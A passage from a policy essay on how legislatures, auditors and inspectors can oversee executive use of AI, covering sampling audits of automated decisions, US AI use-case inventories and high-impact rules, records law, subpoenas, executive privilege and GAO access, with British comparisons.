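| 93%, as in Michigan's review | 2 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | About 150 hours |
| 50 in a million | About 60,000 | About 30,000 hours |

An inspector who checked two of Michigan's automated findings at random would almost certainly have found at least one false accusation. Finding a fault that affects 1% of cases would take one person about a month, and finding one at the rate in the table's last row would take about 17 years.

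These figures depend on the inspector drawing the sample from a complete log. If the agency picks the files or leaves some out, a larger sample may not help. The inspector also has to recognise a fault. An inspector who checked only the arithmetic in Robodebt would have found it correct in file after file, because the mistake was in the legal basis for averaging.

General errors are easier to find when one model handles every case, because the same error tends to recur wherever the same facts do. Almost any sample of cases will then contain it. In an office with a thousand caseworkers, different people make different mistakes, so reading one caseworker's files reveals little about the others' work. With a model, inspectors can also submit invented cases and check the results.

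Narrow errors are harder for inspectors to find. A benefits model might wrongly reject fifty people in a million, all of whom once signed a petition against a minister, and its overall error rate would still look excellent. Inspectors who test the model with invented cases would miss the problem unless they thought to include the petition. If they sampled real files at random, they would need about 60,000 to have a good chance of finding one of the wrongful rejections.

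Software could screen the whole log first. Suppose a checking program catches all fifty bad decisions but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. That leaves about 10,050 flagged files, of which one in 200 is faulty, and the inspector has to read about 600 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. This is a hundredth of the reading needed without screening, even with a fairly mediocre program. But whoever built the bias into the model would presumably try to make the rejections look normal, and the program would save the inspector no work if it missed them.

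A good tip reduces the work further. If a complaint leads the inspector to the petition, and a thousand people in the log had signed it, the fifty bad decisions make up 5% of their cases and checking 59 files is enough. McCubbins and Schwartz presented alarms mainly as an alternative to patrols that takes less effort, but when errors are narrow, a patrol may be practical only after an alarm has shown where to look.

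O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, describes a case that would defeat this kind of sampling. An AI system searches the government's data for possible crimes and recommends prosecutions, and a malicious government uses it against political opponents while ignoring allies. Every prosecution could be of someone who did break the law, so a sample of prosecutions might contain no faulty cases. The allies have no reason to complain. Defendants could complain of selective prosecution, but O'Keefe notes that this is hard to argue successfully. To find the bias, inspectors would have to compare opponents with allies, which requires records of the people the system passed over as well as those it pursued.

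## What are legislators told about the government's AI, and what is kept secret?

To find out which AI systems the U.S. government uses, a congressional committee can start with the AI use-case inventories. Each civilian agency publishes one, listing the AI systems it uses and what they are for. President Trump introduced these lists in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote them into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act.

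The Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, requires OMB to have agencies keep an inventory of their current and planned AI uses and publish it as far as practicable. It exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It does not require agencies to report separately to Congress, so committees get the same list as the public. The requirement expires after five years, around the start of 2028, unless Congress renews it. After that, the lists would depend on the president's instructions.

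### What agencies have to disclose

OMB decides what goes into an entry. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency names the use, gives its stage of development, and describes the problem it is meant to solve, the expected benefits and the system's output. The agency also names any supplier, describes the data behind the model, and states whether the system uses personal information or demographic variables such as age. The form has no field for cost, how many decisions the system affects, or how often the system is wrong.

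An agency that uses AI for any of twenty common office tasks, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, only has to confirm that it does so. A department where thousands of officials draft with a chatbot can disclose this in one line. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

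Agencies have to report more about "high-impact" uses. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that now governs civilian AI, defines these as uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things including people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud against government programmes, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants.

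Once a high-impact system is in full use, the agency answers nine more questions, including whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal. Most are multiple choice, so a committee can learn that a test took place but not the results. Brookings calculated that more than 85% of deployed high-impact entries for 2025 lacked some required risk information.

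Agencies had until April 2026 to put the matching safeguards in place or stop using the system. The memorandum leaves them several ways around this:

- An official can state in writing that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact after all.
- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.
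- Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves them, although agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

An agency can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. It can also withhold details that freedom-of-information law would let it keep secret, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. These rules are sensible as written, but the agency applies them to itself, and the office that checks its work reports to the president.

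### The "principal basis" test

Most disputes about the high-impact label are about whether the AI's output is a *principal* basis for the decision. Under President Biden, it was enough for the AI to significantly influence the outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the new definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, said it was often hard to tell whether an output was the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it played any part in the process.

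An official who accepts nearly every recommendation from a model is still formally the person deciding. The memorandum says that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, but it lets the agency judge how much the official relies on the model. In the 2025 inventory, agencies applied the written exemption to 110 uses, or about one for every four that they classed as high-impact.

Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 85% of those with the old risk labels were labeled high-impact under the new test. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

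Agencies have also applied the test leniently since then. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran a pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans that was absent from its AI inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the inspector general seems to have the better case.

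### How much the totals say

Brookings' 69% growth rate for AI uses in 2025 is better than OMB's 105%. OMB's rate starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, the figure in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but several agencies filed late that year, and FedScoop reported that the updated list has 2,133 uses.

Even that overstates how quickly use grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to reporting research uses that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%. About 9% of the entries are systems that agencies have stopped using. A legislator can't tell from the list how much of the government's work AI now does.

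Individual entries are more useful than the total. The health department's inventory lists tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These tools are a small working version of the presidential proxy Rozenshtein imagined. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested a broader use, telling a conference that AI could compare executive orders and other policy documents to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

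### One entry from the immigration service

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses generative AI to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can find people the agency wants to deport. According to the public entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, extracting the addresses by hand is slow because the records are messy, and the software gives officers better leads.

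| What a committee might ask | What the inventory provides |
|---|---|
| What is the software for? | Extracting addresses to build leads for enforcement officers |
| Is ICE using it? | Yes, the entry lists it as deployed |
| Does ICE have to apply the high-impact safeguards? | No. ICE determined that the use is not high-impact, although OMB presumes that it is |
| Did anyone test it or review it independently? | The form requires an answer only for high-impact uses |
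| How often does it get an address wrong? | The form has no field for this |
| How many people has ICE looked for with its help? | The form has no field for this |

ICE can argue that the software only reads documents and that an officer decides where to go. But if the software gets a house number wrong, officers may turn up at a stranger's door. How often that happens depends on the error rate and on what officers check before they leave, and a committee would have to ask ICE about both. The entry still gives the committee a name, a purpose and an official determination to ask about.

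The public AI inventory may not show legislators that a tool is in use until months after it is deployed. The inventory published in January 2026 included Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. Agents had been using it since May 2025, and the news site 404 Media had already reported on it, according to FedScoop. ICE also used a translation tool for immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed, FedScoop reported in July 2026. ICE classed both tools as high-impact.

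Readers can sometimes learn more from the lists by comparing entries. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* did this and found that the app sends images to matching systems run by the border agency, which also uses them to check travellers at airports. A committee interested in errors by ICE agents would therefore need to question the border agency too.

### What auditors found when they checked

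GAO has repeatedly found agencies' AI inventories incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses had missing or inaccurate data, and that two had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In that later report, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it. They range from yearly inventories and chief AI officers to rules on buying models that the administration considers politically neutral. GAO did not test whether agencies were meeting these requirements. OMB, which writes many of the instructions, declined to meet with GAO for the review.

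Many of these requirements could disappear without a vote in Congress. Five of the 14 documents GAO reviewed were laws, and the other nine were presidential orders or OMB memoranda. President Biden's main order on AI placed more than a hundred requirements on agencies, and President Trump rescinded it when he took office.

The most detailed check so far is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office. GAO could compare the agency's public list of AI uses with its internal one. In 2024 the IRS listed 107 uses internally and published 49 of them. Most of that gap is lawful, because the rules let agencies withhold sensitive and research uses. Even so, a member of Congress reading the public list saw fewer than half of the AI uses the agency knew it had.

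The IRS itself did not know about all the AI it used. Its criminal investigators had bought several AI tools for gathering online information about suspects, and none was in the internal inventory. Some officials hadn't realised that the rules covered AI bought from contractors. Others didn't know that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the agency, used AI. GAO also found 62 entries with at least one flaw, such as no stated benefit or stage of development. The team that checked entries had suspended its reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

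Two House Democrats, then in the minority, asked for the GAO audit. It took nearly two years, and the inventory GAO examined was nine months old when the report came out. An audit can uncover things a public list omits, but because agencies add systems every month, it will usually be out of date by the time it is published.

The SBA released its first AI inventory in March 2026, after years without publishing one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business contracting, says SBA officials could not work out why the agency had not published earlier ones, because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed. The House Small Business Committee then advanced a bill to require an annual report on the agency's AI. An auditor found a gap and a committee responded, which is roughly how the system should work, but the Act has no penalty for an agency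 that publishes nothing.

### The British register

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, collects more information than the American form. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, which is closer to the old Biden test than to "principal basis". Its template has fields for how often officials use a tool, how well the model performs, and what part a person plays in the decision. With that information, a committee could at least estimate how many people a system's errors affect.

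UK government departments were slow to publish information about their use of AI. In February 2024, the government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments, by policy rather than by statute. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the standard's public register held only 33 records in January 2025. The committee considered this a serious gap, given how widely ministers wanted to spread AI.

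An opposition member chairs that committee, which partly offsets the usual weakness of a parliament with a loyal government majority. The committee can question senior officials in public about missing records, and it draws on the work of the National Audit Office, parliament's auditor, but it can't order a department to publish. Both the British standard and the American lists exclude national security. The British standard has the better form, but the American lists are backed by statute and cover far more systems.

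### The double black box

The American inventories leave out the military and intelligence agencies, which probably have the government's most consequential AI. They also lack some information about civilian law enforcement. The Justice Department acknowledges withholding part of its inventory under existing restrictions on sharing, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

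Ashley Deeks, a former White House national security lawyer, examines this combination of opaque AI and official secrecy in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The secrecy shuts out the public, most judges and most members of Congress. Opacity and secrecy make each other harder to deal with. Outside researchers often find faults in commercial models by testing them, but they can't test a model they don't know exists. A legislator with clearance can be briefed on a secret system, but the official giving the briefing may not know why it picked a particular target.

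Congress deals with secret activity mainly through a few committees. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees receive written notice within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations and of sensitive military cyber operations. In Rozenshtein's example of an automated counterattack on a foreign power, the armed services committees would probably get official notice within two days, well after television news had reported the attack.

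These duties to notify Congress depend on the kind of operation, so using a model instead of analysts to propose targets would not by itself trigger a notice. Members who learn something troubling in a classified briefing generally can't discuss it in public, and few of their staff can help them understand it. Complaints alert Congress to problems in benefit programmes, but it receives few about these operations because the people affected may be abroad, dead, or unaware that an AI system was involved.

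Recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set military policy, have added some reporting duties specific to AI. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. That definition excludes systems that recommend targets for a person to approve and systems that search intercepted messages for suspects.

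### A law modelled on covert action

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Deeks proposes a more general duty under a framework statute, which would set procedures for a whole class of decisions without deciding any of them in advance. Her model is the covert action law, which Congress strengthened in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, when officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

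Covert action is activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its role. Before an agency begins a covert action, the president must sign a written finding that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. The president must report the finding to the intelligence committees, normally before the action starts, and must report significant changes later. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders.

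Deeks would apply the same pattern to high-risk national security AI. Congress would define which systems count, senior officials would have to approve them, and the committees would receive notice. Putting their names to these decisions would give officials a reason to ask whether lawyers have reviewed a system and whether it works. Officials who have to justify a system to a committee will probably also want better answers from the engineers first. This internal scrutiny may matter as much as the notice itself.

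The hardest part is defining what must be reported to the committees. A covert action is a separate operation with a beginning and a purpose, but an AI model can be a component in dozens of programmes, and its supplier may update it every few weeks. A broad definition would overwhelm the committees with notices, while a narrow one would let agencies make the same arguments that civilian agencies already make about "principal basis", but where no outsider could see them. The covert action law has a similar problem because it exempts "traditional military activities", and lawyers have long disputed where those end.

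Agencies could also comply with notice requirements while telling Congress very little. Hegseth's letters to the committees about Anthropic, for example, included nothing about the alternatives the department had considered. A notice that the Pentagon has approved an "AI-enabled decision support tool" would be similarly unhelpful. An AI statute would need to specify what a notice must include, such as the system's purpose, test results, known failures, and what a person must check before acting.

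The military would also object that approvals take time while rivals deploy their own systems. This is a strong objection to approving each use separately, but a weaker one to Deeks's proposal, because officials could approve a class of system and its limits once, before anyone needs it. Frequent updates would still cause delays if each one counted as a significant change. Congress could reduce those delays by requiring a new notice only when an update changes what the system may do or makes its test results much worse.

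Notifying a committee also does not give it a veto. Members who dislike a covert action can protest privately to the president or try to cut off its funding. They would have the same options with AI unless Congress required its own approval in advance.

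## Can a legislature compel the executive to hand over AI records?

ICE's inventory entry for its address-finding software gives no error rate, so a committee that wants one has to get it from ICE's own records. Congress can demand such records and sometimes gets them. But the agency may already have lawfully deleted them, and a president who tells officials to refuse can usually delay an answer for years.

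### What there is to ask for

The table lists the main kinds of material a committee might want. The last column follows the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The Federal Records Act governs which documents agencies must keep.

| Material | What it could show | Does an agency have to keep it as a federal record? |
|---|---|---|
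| Contracts | What the agency bought and what it may do with it | Yes |
| Test results | How often the system is wrong | Yes |
| Instructions given to the model | The rules officials wanted it to follow | Probably, as code written by or for the agency |
| Prompts | What officials asked | Only if the agency saves them in its own system and staff share them or use them officially |
| Outputs | What the system told officials | Only if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business |
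| System logs | Who or what used the system, when, and with what result | Only once the agency extracts and uses them, for instance in an investigation |
| The model itself | How it would treat other cases | Yes if the agency built it, paid for it or changed it significantly. No if it is a standard commercial product |

System logs would probably help an inspector most, but they have the weakest protection. An agency may log everything its employees do with an AI system without the log becoming a federal record, and it can delete non-records without permission. Even prompts and outputs that count as records may not last long. An agency can destroy a record it used only to create another one as soon as the later one exists, so it may lawfully delete a prompt the same day the prompt produced a memo.

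The archives agency is treating AI much as it treats rough notes, which officials have never had to file. That makes sense when someone is exploring ideas with a chatbot, but it makes less sense when a model decides benefit claims, because the log is then closer to a case file. The guidance requires agencies' policies to "make possible a proper scrutiny by the Congress", but each agency decides for itself what counts as a record. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* has a broader list of AI records, including prompts, instructions, parameters and training data.

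A committee can demand material that isn't a federal record, as long as it still exists. An early letter asking the agency to preserve its logs may therefore matter more than a later subpoena. Destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, but the Congressional Research Service points out that only the executive can prosecute it.

### An AI model for the president

Rozenshtein's presidential proxy would convey the president's preferences to the agencies. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a system that carries information up to the president to be more important. Separate AI agents, perhaps one for each major department, would draw on classified and unclassified data and feed a single model in the Oval Office, which the president would consult as he might an adviser. DiNapoli calls this inevitable largely because chief executives and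 federal employees already use AI in similar ways, which gives the prediction some support but does not prove it.

Congress would probably find the proxy easier to examine than the Oval Office model. If Treasury staff ran a draft through the proxy, the exchange could end up in a Treasury system, where the rules for agency records apply. The Oval Office model would keep its records in the White House, where the Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies instead. DiNapoli thinks this act may cover the president's prompts, the model's answers and some of its training data. Most other rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it preserves prompts, outputs and logs.

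The administration no longer accepts that the 1978 law is valid. In April, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive, concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the Act exceeds Congress's powers. Part of its argument is about oversight. The office wrote that the Act "serves no identifiable and valid legislative purpose", as quoted in Good Morning America's *DOJ, rejecting decades-old law, says Trump can keep his presidential records* (2026). The executive by custom treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

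The opinion looks weak given precedent. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Letter to OLC* (2026) cites a Supreme Court ruling on President Nixon's papers, which held that Congress may regulate material generated in the executive branch. In May 2026 a district court found the Act probably constitutional and ordered White House offices and staff to follow it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. The order does not cover the president or vice president, so staff who ran a presidential model would probably have to keep its logs, but the president could still delete a conversation himself without violating the order. The government appealed, and the appeals judges questioned its position in October (Hallas, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026).

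### From letter to lawsuit

If a House committee wants ICE's tests of its address software, the chair starts by requesting them in a letter. Agencies answer many such requests in part or in full.

If ICE refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to produce documents or testify. Most House committee chairs can do this alone after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without that member's consent. Most House committees can also have their lawyers question witnesses privately under oath. This would suit an inquiry into software, since the engineer who set up a system usually knows more about it than the head of the agency. House rules bar agency lawyers from these sessions, which the executive considers unconstitutional when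 the testimony might involve privileged matters.

The president may then claim executive privilege, the right to withhold certain communications to protect the executive's work. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1974, in *United States v. Nixon*, but still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes to a criminal court. The claim is strongest for advice to the president, and a table of software errors reveals little of that advice. The Oval Office model's records would be a harder case. A standard argument for the privilege is that advisers will be less frank if Congress can read their advice. That argument doesn't apply to software, so the model's answers seem to deserve less protection than an aide's memo. The case for protecting the president's prompts is stronger, because they show what he was considering.

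The two sides usually negotiate next, and the courts expect them to. ICE might offer a summary of its tests, or let committee staff read the full results without taking copies. Such an agreement can work well for a memo, but for an AI system, a summary may leave out the cases the committee needs, and the committee can't tell without seeing the log.

If talks fail, the House can vote to hold the official in contempt, a formal finding that the official has defied it. An 1857 law makes such defiance a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and is unlikely to do so when the president has told the official to refuse. The threat still has some effect. In the 1990s the White House handed over disputed papers about its travel office on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

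The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena. In the leading case, the House Judiciary Committee sued Donald McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, whom it had subpoenaed in April 2019. A panel of three appeals judges dismissed the suit in early 2020, holding that courts could not settle such disputes between the branches. The full appeals court reversed that decision, but the panel dismissed the case again because no statute gave the House a right to sue. The full court agreed to review that ruling too, and the parties settled in May 2021 before it decided. The committee got a private interview with this one witness more than two years after it subpoenaed him, when Trump had already left office.

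The ruling that House committees may sue to enforce subpoenas still stands in Washington, D.C. A statute lets the Senate bring such suits too, but not against executive officials who claim a governmental privilege.

Each chamber also has an older power to arrest people who defy it, which neither appears to have used since the 1930s. Senator Sam Ervin's threat to use it during the Watergate inquiry helped persuade Nixon to let his aides testify. An attempt to arrest a cabinet secretary today would be dramatic and might well end in court anyway.

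### Subpoenas to suppliers

A committee may do better to ask the company that supplies the AI. A company has no executive privilege of its own, and the Senate's statute lets the chamber sue it directly. The company may also hold the only surviving copy of a conversation, because under the archives guidance an agency has not necessarily "received" one that stays on a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Claude. In other arrangements, the supplier has no record of how the agency used the AI. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could have given Congress its contract drafts and correspondence but nothing showing what the military did with the model.

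The executive can still try to block a subpoena to a private company. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for records of warrantless wiretaps the government had requested. AT&T was prepared to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it on national security grounds. The appeals court declined to rule for either side and told both branches to negotiate, which they did for many months. A subpoena to an AI supplier with a classified contract would probably prompt the same kind of suit.

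Presidents can also sue to protect their own papers. In April 2019 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Mazars, Trump's accounting firm, for his financial records, and Trump went to court to block it. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to consider four things in such cases:

- whether the legislative purpose really requires the president's papers, or Congress could get the information elsewhere;
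- whether the subpoena is broader than it needs to be;
- how good the committee's evidence is that it has a legislative purpose;
- how much the subpoena would burden the president.

The lower courts then reconsidered the demand, and the parties settled in September 2022, more than three years after the subpoena. Mazars concerned a president's personal papers, so the test may not apply to an ordinary agency's AI contract. A president could certainly invoke it, though, if a committee asked a supplier for Oval Office prompts. A request for everything the model had ever produced would probably fail, so the committee would do best to ask for the logs of particular decisions and explain what legislation they might inform.

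Suppliers have their own reasons to resist, since test methods and model files are trade secrets and the Anthropic dispute showed that angering the government can hurt a supplier.

### How Congress asked about DOGE's AI

The 2025 attempts to learn how DOGE, the White House cost-cutting team, used AI did not lead to a subpoena. In February, *The Washington Post* reported that the team was putting Education Department data into an AI tool to review the department's spending. In March, House Democrats, who were in the minority, wrote to 24 agencies asking for evidence that their use of AI complied with the law.

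In April Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a resolution of inquiry, a House motion that asks the president for documents. Government Executive's *Top oversight Dem files resolution to demand answers from DOGE on AI* reports that she wanted any document about DOGE's use of government data in AI systems, the tools it had deployed, the data it had fed into them, and the privacy and security approvals for each. The approvals alone would have shown whether anyone had checked the tools first.

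Minority members like resolutions of inquiry because a committee has only 14 days to act before the sponsor's side can try to force a vote of the whole House. The majority can suspend that deadline. At the end of April 2025, House Republicans passed a procedural rule that stopped the 14-day count for all resolutions of inquiry until the end of September. The House never adopted Stansbury's resolution, and even if it had, the president could have declined the request.

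The Democrats tried again in June, at a hearing on government AI published as the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Representative Stephen Lynch moved to subpoena Elon Musk, after citing reports that DOGE had fed personal data into unvetted AI software and that Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company, was running on Homeland Security systems without approval. A Republican moved to set Lynch's motion aside, which ended debate, and the chair declared on a voice vote that the Republican had won. Lynch demanded a recorded vote. The chair paused the hearing for the clerk to get ready, while Democrats complained that the majority was waiting for its absent members. The Republicans won the recorded vote. All five witnesses came from outside the government, so nobody who had worked for DOGE was there to answer Lynch's questions.

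### Whether Congress wants to know

The DOGE episode supports a serious objection to much of the worry about executive AI, which is that Congress may lack the will, rather than the information, to oversee the executive. The framers of the US Constitution expected members of Congress to defend Congress against the president. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that members are loyal to their parties instead, so the branches compete when different parties control them and mostly cooperate when one party controls both.

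The evidence broadly suggests that legislatures investigate the executive more under divided government, with one important exception. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted the investigations of the executive that made headlines between 1946 and 1990, and found about as many under unified government as under divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) used a broader measure and found that divided government brought more investigations and longer ones. A major scandal may force even a friendly majority to act. But much of what a committee would want to know about an AI system wouldn't make headlines, so a friendly majority may not pursue it.

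*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) describes a range of tools the minority can use in the meantime, between shutting Congress down and doing nothing. They include rights under chamber rules and statutes, procedural tactics to gain leverage, information from outside sources, and reports of the minority's own. Under one statute, an agency shall give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, who ask for it. Democrats used it in 2017 to seek records about Trump's Washington hotel. An appeals court ruled at the end of 2020 that they could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling after they dropped the case, so it is unclear whether a court would enforce the statute. Members can also ask GAO, which has its own right to agency records, to investigate.

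Congress's will to investigate depends partly on the information available, because a majority can more easily ignore a problem when the public has seen no evidence of it. If an election later produces a majority that wants to investigate, it still can't recover logs that an agency deleted two years earlier.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), and will take control of the committees and their subpoena power in January 2027. Their likely targets include Musk and immigration enforcement, and either inquiry could lead to AI records. They won't have the votes to override a presidential veto (Gioino, *‘Lawyer up’*, 2026), so they can't easily change the law if the administration refuses to hand over records.

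Committees also have little time. The McGahn dispute took about 25 months from subpoena to interview, longer than the 24 months a Congress lasts. A committee that issued a subpoena in January 2027 and waited as long would get its answer in February 2029, after the president's term had ended. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. The new House would also have to reissue the subpoena, because House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress. Committees that want AI records from this administration will therefore have to rely mainly on bargaining, above all over money.

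### The British House of Commons

The House of Commons can demand government papers by a simple vote, usually on a motion called a humble address, which formally asks the monarch to have ministers produce them. Ministers cannot block the demand in court, because British courts do not review proceedings in Parliament. If ministers refuse, the House itself decides whether they are in contempt.

A legislature can force disclosure very quickly. On 13 November 2018 the House of Commons demanded the full legal advice on the agreement for leaving the European Union. Ministers offered a summary. On 4 December the House voted by 311 to 293 to find them in contempt, and the government published the advice the next day. The dispute took 22 days, even though lawyers and ministers had a strong tradition of keeping such advice secret. A similar motion could ask for a department's AI test results or the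 instructions it gave a model.

The motion succeeded, however, because the government of the day had no majority of its own. A government with a loyal majority can vote such a motion down. Its opponents can still use the debate to embarrass it, and governments sometimes give way to avoid a rebellion, but the opponents cannot go to court. An American committee can, and it has a chance of winning against a hostile president if it can wait for a ruling.

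The British power has also failed against a government without a majority. In September 2019 the Commons demanded messages about the decision to suspend parliament, including messages advisers had sent from private accounts and on WhatsApp. The government refused, arguing that the House could not require it to search its staff's personal phones. A general election in December gave the government a large majority, and the new House did not pursue the demand.

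## Can the legislature's auditor get into the executive's systems?

A statute gives GAO, Congress's audit office, the right to see agency records, so it can request them without a vote of either chamber and start work even when committee majorities would rather not investigate. Its auditors can also spend months on a single system, which few committee staff have time to do. But GAO runs into difficulty when an agency refuses its request.

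### From request to lawsuit

Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information he or she requires about the agency's duties, activities, organisation and finances. On a plain reading, that includes any system logs that still exist, even ones that don't count as federal records.

If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the statute sets out four steps:

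1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it.
2. The agency has 20 days to reply. It must describe any record it withholds and explain why.
3. If GAO still can't see the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish anyone who disobeys its order.

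GAO could therefore be in court about six weeks after its first formal letter. But it can't sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which rules out suits over much of the most secret AI. It also can't sue for records that another statute specifically shields from it.

The president or the budget director can also block a suit by issuing a certification within 20 days of the Comptroller General's report. It must state both that freedom-of-information law would allow the government to withhold the record as internal deliberation or law-enforcement material and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". It must also include a complete explanation, and neither official can delegate it.

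A budget director might try this with the error tests on ICE's address-finding software, which is a law-enforcement tool. It would be harder with a model that calculates farm subsidies, because its test results are neither deliberative nor law-enforcement records. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse it access.

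The statute also lets GAO subpoena a supplier's records if a law or an agreement already gives GAO access to them. An agency that buys an AI system could therefore help its future auditors by writing into the contract that GAO may inspect logs and test results.

### The suit against Vice President Cheney

In 2002, GAO sued a federal official for records for the first time. The year before, Vice President Dick Cheney had led a task force on energy policy, and two House Democrats, then in the minority, asked GAO to find out whom it had met. Cheney's lawyers replied that GAO could examine only the costs. They sent 77 pages, some of which listed dollar amounts without showing what the money had bought, according to GAO's chronology of the dispute (2025). GAO dropped its request for minutes and notes and asked only for facts such as names, dates and costs, but Cheney still refused.

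The White House could have stopped the suit by issuing a certification, but it never did. GAO argued in court that the administration was trying to avoid the political consequences of certifying the records or claiming executive privilege.

Judge Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. In Bates's view, the Comptroller General, David Walker, had suffered no such injury, personally or as an agent of Congress. Bates also stressed that no chamber or committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. Four Senate committee chairmen had urged GAO to continue, but he noted that they had not claimed to speak for their committees.

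GAO thought the ruling was wrong but decided not to appeal, because the case would have taken several more years. The Congressional Research Service warned in its report *Walker v. Cheney* that the ruling could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive.

The heads of the Energy Department, the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also sat on the task force. By the end of August 2001 all three agencies had given GAO what it wanted from them, including the dates of their meetings, and only the White House still refused. GAO would probably also get more AI records from the departments than from the White House. It has a fair chance of seeing the logs of a benefits system, and a much smaller chance of seeing what a president asked a model in the Oval Office.

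### The 2017 access law

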